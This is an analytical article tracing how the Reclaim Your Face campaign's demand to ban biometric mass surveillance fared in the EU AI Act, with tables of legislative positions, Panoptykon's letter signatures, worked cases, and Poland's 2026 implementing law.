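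## How much of the demanded ban reached the AI Act?

The AI Act bans the police from identifying passers-by with live facial recognition, except in three situations. This is much less than Reclaim Your Face had asked for. The police can still search recorded footage, and the ban does not apply to shops, stadiums and other private operators acting for themselves. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a text close to the campaign's demand, but then gave up most of what the campaign wanted in negotiations with the member states' governments.

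### The demand and the legislative texts

The coalition originally wanted to ban indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted uses of biometrics in public places. The Commission's April 2021 proposal dealt with the narrower category of remote biometric identification (RBI), and campaigners reworded their demand to match. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) calls for a ban on all RBI in publicly accessible spaces, live or after the event, by any operator and without exceptions.

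| Text | Whom did the ban cover? | Did it cover post RBI? | Exceptions for live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign's demand | Everyone | Yes | None |
| Commission, April 2021 | Law enforcement | No | Searches for specific victims of crime, including missing children; imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks; suspects in 32 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years |
| Parliament's resolution, October 2021 | Law enforcement | Yes, if it led to mass surveillance | None |
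| Council, December 2022 | Law enforcement | No | The Commission's, plus threats to health and critical infrastructure, and other offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Everyone | Yes, except to investigate a serious crime with a judge's approval | None |
| Final Act, Article 5(1)(h) | Law enforcement | No | Searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks; suspects in 16 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

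In EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022), campaigners objected that the Commission's proposed ban left out retrospective ("post") remote biometric identification, applied only to law enforcement and contained exceptions that could become a "blueprint" for mass surveillance. The final Act kept all three features, although it narrowed the exceptions.

The omission of post RBI matters most in practice because, according to EDRi, it is far more common than live use. EDRi also argues that it can be more intrusive, since the police can reconstruct where someone went and whom they met over weeks or months. This argument is convincing for searches through a whole city's footage, but less so when the police compare one image of a robber from a shop camera with photos of convicted robbers, because that search need not process bystanders' faces. A ban on all post RBI would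 stop both kinds of search. Parliament tried to separate them in 2023 by allowing targeted searches to investigate a serious crime that had already happened.

Parliament first took a position in October 2021, in a resolution on AI in criminal law that passed by 377 votes to 248. It called for a ban on biometric processing by law enforcement that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. The resolution was not binding and did not deal with private companies. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, then widened the exceptions. EDRi says that Germany dissented and that Austria reportedly did too.

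In the deal negotiators reached in December 2023, Parliament gave up the bans on use by private operators and on remote biometric identification in recorded footage, but secured narrower exceptions to the ban on live police use and stricter conditions for using them. Before the police can scan a crowd live, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

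The campaign's secondary demands did somewhat better. According to EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), the Act bans the following:

- Building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or CCTV.
- Emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Some software that sorts people by sensitive characteristics, though not by gender or disability, and with an exception for police "labelling or filtering".

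EDRi calls the Act "largely disappointing" and warns that it could legalise live facial recognition. However, police can use the exceptions in Article 5 only after their member state passes a law allowing it, and each state can choose to allow only some of the exceptions or none. The campaign therefore lost the EU-wide ban but can still win a complete ban on police use country by country, as EDRi's guide recognises.

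### The open letters and Panoptykon's signatures

Panoptykon signed three of the coalition's four main letters from 2021 and 2022.

| Date | Addressed to | Panoptykon's signature |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2021 | Six members of the European Commission | Yes, as a member of EDRi |
| 1 April 2021 | Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner | Yes |
| June 2021 | Governments, courts, companies and investors worldwide | No |
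| 10 May 2022 | MEPs | Yes |

The January letter, EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), went beyond facial recognition and also called for limits on predictive policing, border technology and automated welfare decisions. As an example of the last, it cited Poland's use of data to profile unemployed people and linked to a Panoptykon report on the practice. That link is the clearest trace of Panoptykon's own research in the letters, though the report is not about biometrics.

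By April the coalition was concentrating on mass surveillance. In *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), 52 organisations told Reynders that existing law was failing. The GDPR prohibits most processing of biometric data, but the organisations argued that operators were misusing its consent exception. The directive on police data allows such processing only where strictly necessary, and they said authorities applied this test badly.

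The June letter, which AlgorithmWatch published as *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies*, was global and more radical. It rejected a moratorium on the grounds that further study would only confirm the case for a permanent ban, and it asked legislators to keep facial recognition results out of criminal trials. Panoptykon is not on the list of signatories in Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*, which the organisers last updated in December 2021. Its absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because EDRi helped draft the letter and Panoptykon signed the May 2022 letter, which asked MEPs to cover private operators and post RBI and to delete every exception.

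These signatures show that Panoptykon supported the demand at each stage of the EU debate, but not that it helped write the letters or lobby MEPs. EDRi's 2024 guide gives some evidence of who did the detailed work. In it, EDRi thanks individual staff from ten partners or pairs of partners, including Access Now, Bits of Freedom and the Hermes Center, for their long collaboration on biometrics and the AI Act. Panoptykon is not among these partners. EDRi does thank Karolina Iwańska, who had previously worked at Panoptykon, but lists her under the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law.

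### Did campaigners cause the proposed ban?

EDRi published the campaign's claim that the Commission put forward its draft "as a direct result" of work by organisations like Reclaim Your Face. The timing gives this some support. According to EDRi, commissioner Margrethe Vestager saw no need for new rules on biometrics in November 2020. Five months later, after the coalition had sent two letters and started its citizens' initiative, the Commission proposed a ban.

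But others were pressing for the same thing. By April, 116 MEPs had written to the Commission. According to Reclaim Your Face, 61 MEPs from several political groups sent two more letters in the week before the proposal. Campaigners may have had an indirect influence by persuading some of these MEPs.

The idea of a ban was also older than the campaign. The Commission had reportedly considered a temporary ban before EDRi published its position paper. In June 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, backed a moratorium on automated recognition of people in public spaces. In its letter to Reynders, the coalition thanked the Commission for having "so far agreed with the principle of a ban", so the letter can hardly have caused that agreement.

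In June 2021, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board went further and jointly called for a general ban on such recognition in public spaces. The Commission had published its proposal two months earlier, so their call could not have influenced it. The call may well have contributed to Parliament's resolution that October, because it gave MEPs an official source for a demand they had mostly heard from activists.

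The campaign was probably one of several causes of the ban, so calling the ban a "direct result" of it overstates its influence. The Commission's proposal is also evidence against that description. It rejected the campaigners' position on retrospective remote biometric identification, private operators and exceptions, which would be hard to explain if the Commission had simply been responding to them.

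### The amendments of 2022

The evidence of influence is better in Parliament. The committees responsible for the Act tabled hundreds of amendments on biometrics in June 2022, after campaigners had spent months meeting MEPs. EDRi counted 177 MEPs who wanted a stronger ban than the Commission's. Of these, 24 proposed a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, and another 18 proposed banning all live use but not retrospective use.

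EDRi also says that the 24 represented 158 MEPs, because some of them were negotiating for their political groups. This figure is an estimate of potential support, not a count of MEPs who had backed the text. Only three MEPs, from the centre-right European People's Party, tabled amendments to regulate RBI without banning it, and 14 MEPs tabled amendments for a weaker ban. These numbers don't reliably measure opposition, because MEPs who were content with the Commission's draft had no reason to table an amendment.

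One of Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei, supported the full ban. The other, Dragoș Tudorache, accepted all of the campaign's main demands by 2022 except the one on post RBI, though a year earlier he had said a prohibition was the wrong approach. Parliament's position of June 2023 fell between the two men's views. Tudorache's change of mind is some of the best evidence that the lobbying worked, although EDRi does not show what caused it.

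### The case against a complete ban

Supporters of exceptions had a serious argument in cases such as child abduction. Under the campaign's text, no judge could have allowed the police to scan a railway station for the child, even for an hour. Both the Commission and the Council wrote exceptions for such searches.

EDRi compares any exception to "drilling a hole in a bucket, no matter how small the hole". The comparison is more persuasive about equipment than about law. To find an abducted child in the first hour, the police need cameras and software already in place. Once they have paid for these, extending the list of permitted uses costs little. That governments will extend it is a prediction, and the Act's requirement for approval in each case is meant to prevent this. Someone who trusts the courts to refuse weak requests will find the exceptions tolerable. In Poland, Panoptykon had long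 complained about the lack of control over surveillance, which makes that trust harder to justify.

The Union of Entrepreneurs and Employers (ZPP), a Polish employers' organisation, emphasised in its *Position of the Chief Expert in digital economy* (2022) that companies and institutions widely use biometrics to verify identity and control access to computer systems. A loosely worded ban could affect these uses too. The campaign had largely addressed this concern by 2023. EDRi's proposed ban did not cover verification or identification at a kiosk or gate that scans only the person standing in front of it. The campaign's main disagreement with industry was over systems that scan everyone in view.

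### Three cases under the final rule

The Act prohibits police from scanning faces in a Warsaw crowd live unless one of the three exceptions applies and Polish law allows it. A general wish to know who is at a demonstration would never qualify. Cameras that only count people or look for abandoned luggage are different because they do not identify anyone. Kaźmierczak (2026) explains in *Kamera widzi tłum, algorytm szuka twarzy. UE stawia twardą granicę* that the most serious intrusion begins when the system compares passers-by with a database.

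If the police record the demonstration and search the footage the next day, Article 5(1)(h) no longer applies. The Act treats such later searches, known as post RBI, as high-risk. Police need approval to search for a suspect, except when first identifying one, and the Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. EDRi expected these rules to apply from mid-2026. However, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including these, to December 2027. Until then, the main limits come from the directive on police data and the Polish law that implements it.

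The ban in Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act does not cover a private stadium that matches fans' faces with a list of banned supporters. The stadium counts as publicly accessible even though fans buy tickets, but the club is not a law enforcement body. The ban could apply if the club scanned faces on behalf of the police. EDRi maintains that the Act treats all remote biometric identification by private operators as already prohibited. This overstates what the Act does, because the prohibition comes from Article 9 of the GDPR, which has exceptions.

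The club probably can't rely on consent, because a fan who must accept scanning to see the match has no free choice. It would need another exception, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest. According to Reclaim Your Face, the vice-president of the Dutch data protection authority said that companies were abusing this exception. The Dutch government's example of a valid use was the security of a nuclear power plant. But other national laws can permit more. The letter to Reynders criticises Denmark for passing legislation that led to "legal" biometric surveillance of football crowds. Whether stadiums can scan fans therefore depends on national law and on whether regulators enforce the GDPR.

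When the state requires selfies from people in quarantine, an app like Home Quarantine verifies that each selfie shows the right person. Neither the AI Act's ban on remote biometric identification nor its high-risk rules for such identification apply to this verification. The GDPR still governs it, as it did in 2020. The same software would become an identification system if officials used it to search for a face among everyone's photos.

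### Poland after the ban took effect

The prohibitions have applied throughout the EU since 2 February 2025. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Panoptykon signed a letter that year against facial recognition at Pride. Attending a banned march is far less serious than the offences in the Act's exceptions, so live identification of marchers would be unlawful. The prohibition does not cover police identifying them later from recordings, a gap campaigners had been warning about since 2021.

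Poland took longer to create an authority to enforce the Act. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed a law on AI systems on 11 June 2026. Starużyk's *Przełomowy piątek w Pałacu Prezydenckim. Karol Nawrocki zdecydował w sprawie kluczowych ustaw* (2026) reports that President Karol Nawrocki signed it on 24 July. The final version, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), appeared in the official journal three days later and sets up a Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence. People will be able to complain about breaches, and the commission could start work in November 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026). The ban will have been in force for 21 months by then.

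The law appears to leave police use of RBI open. The version that the Sejm passed in June, *Ustawa z dnia 11 czerwca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), amends ten other laws, but not the Police Act, where one would expect a new police power. Its chapters on supervision and inspections contain no such power either. Without a law that permits live scanning, the Polish police cannot use the AI Act's exceptions. This protects people in Poland for now, but a future government could remove the protection by passing an ordinary law. If there were an explicit national ban, that government would at least have to repeal it. There is too little evidence to tell whether Panoptykon asked for such a ban.

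The supervisory commission normally inspects remotely and gives seven days' notice, but it can order an on-site inspection if it suspects harm to fundamental rights. An advisory council of 9 to 15 members can pass on requests to open proceedings. Foundations that work on human rights or new technologies can nominate candidates for the council, so Panoptykon may be able to put someone forward. However, the commission chooses the members, and the council's opinions do not bind it.

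The commission has no authority over the intelligence services. Like the AI Act, the Sejm's text exempts their national security work. It makes the prime minister or the minister who coordinates the services responsible for checking how they use AI. Panoptykon had long found control of the services inadequate, and under this text that control stays within the government.
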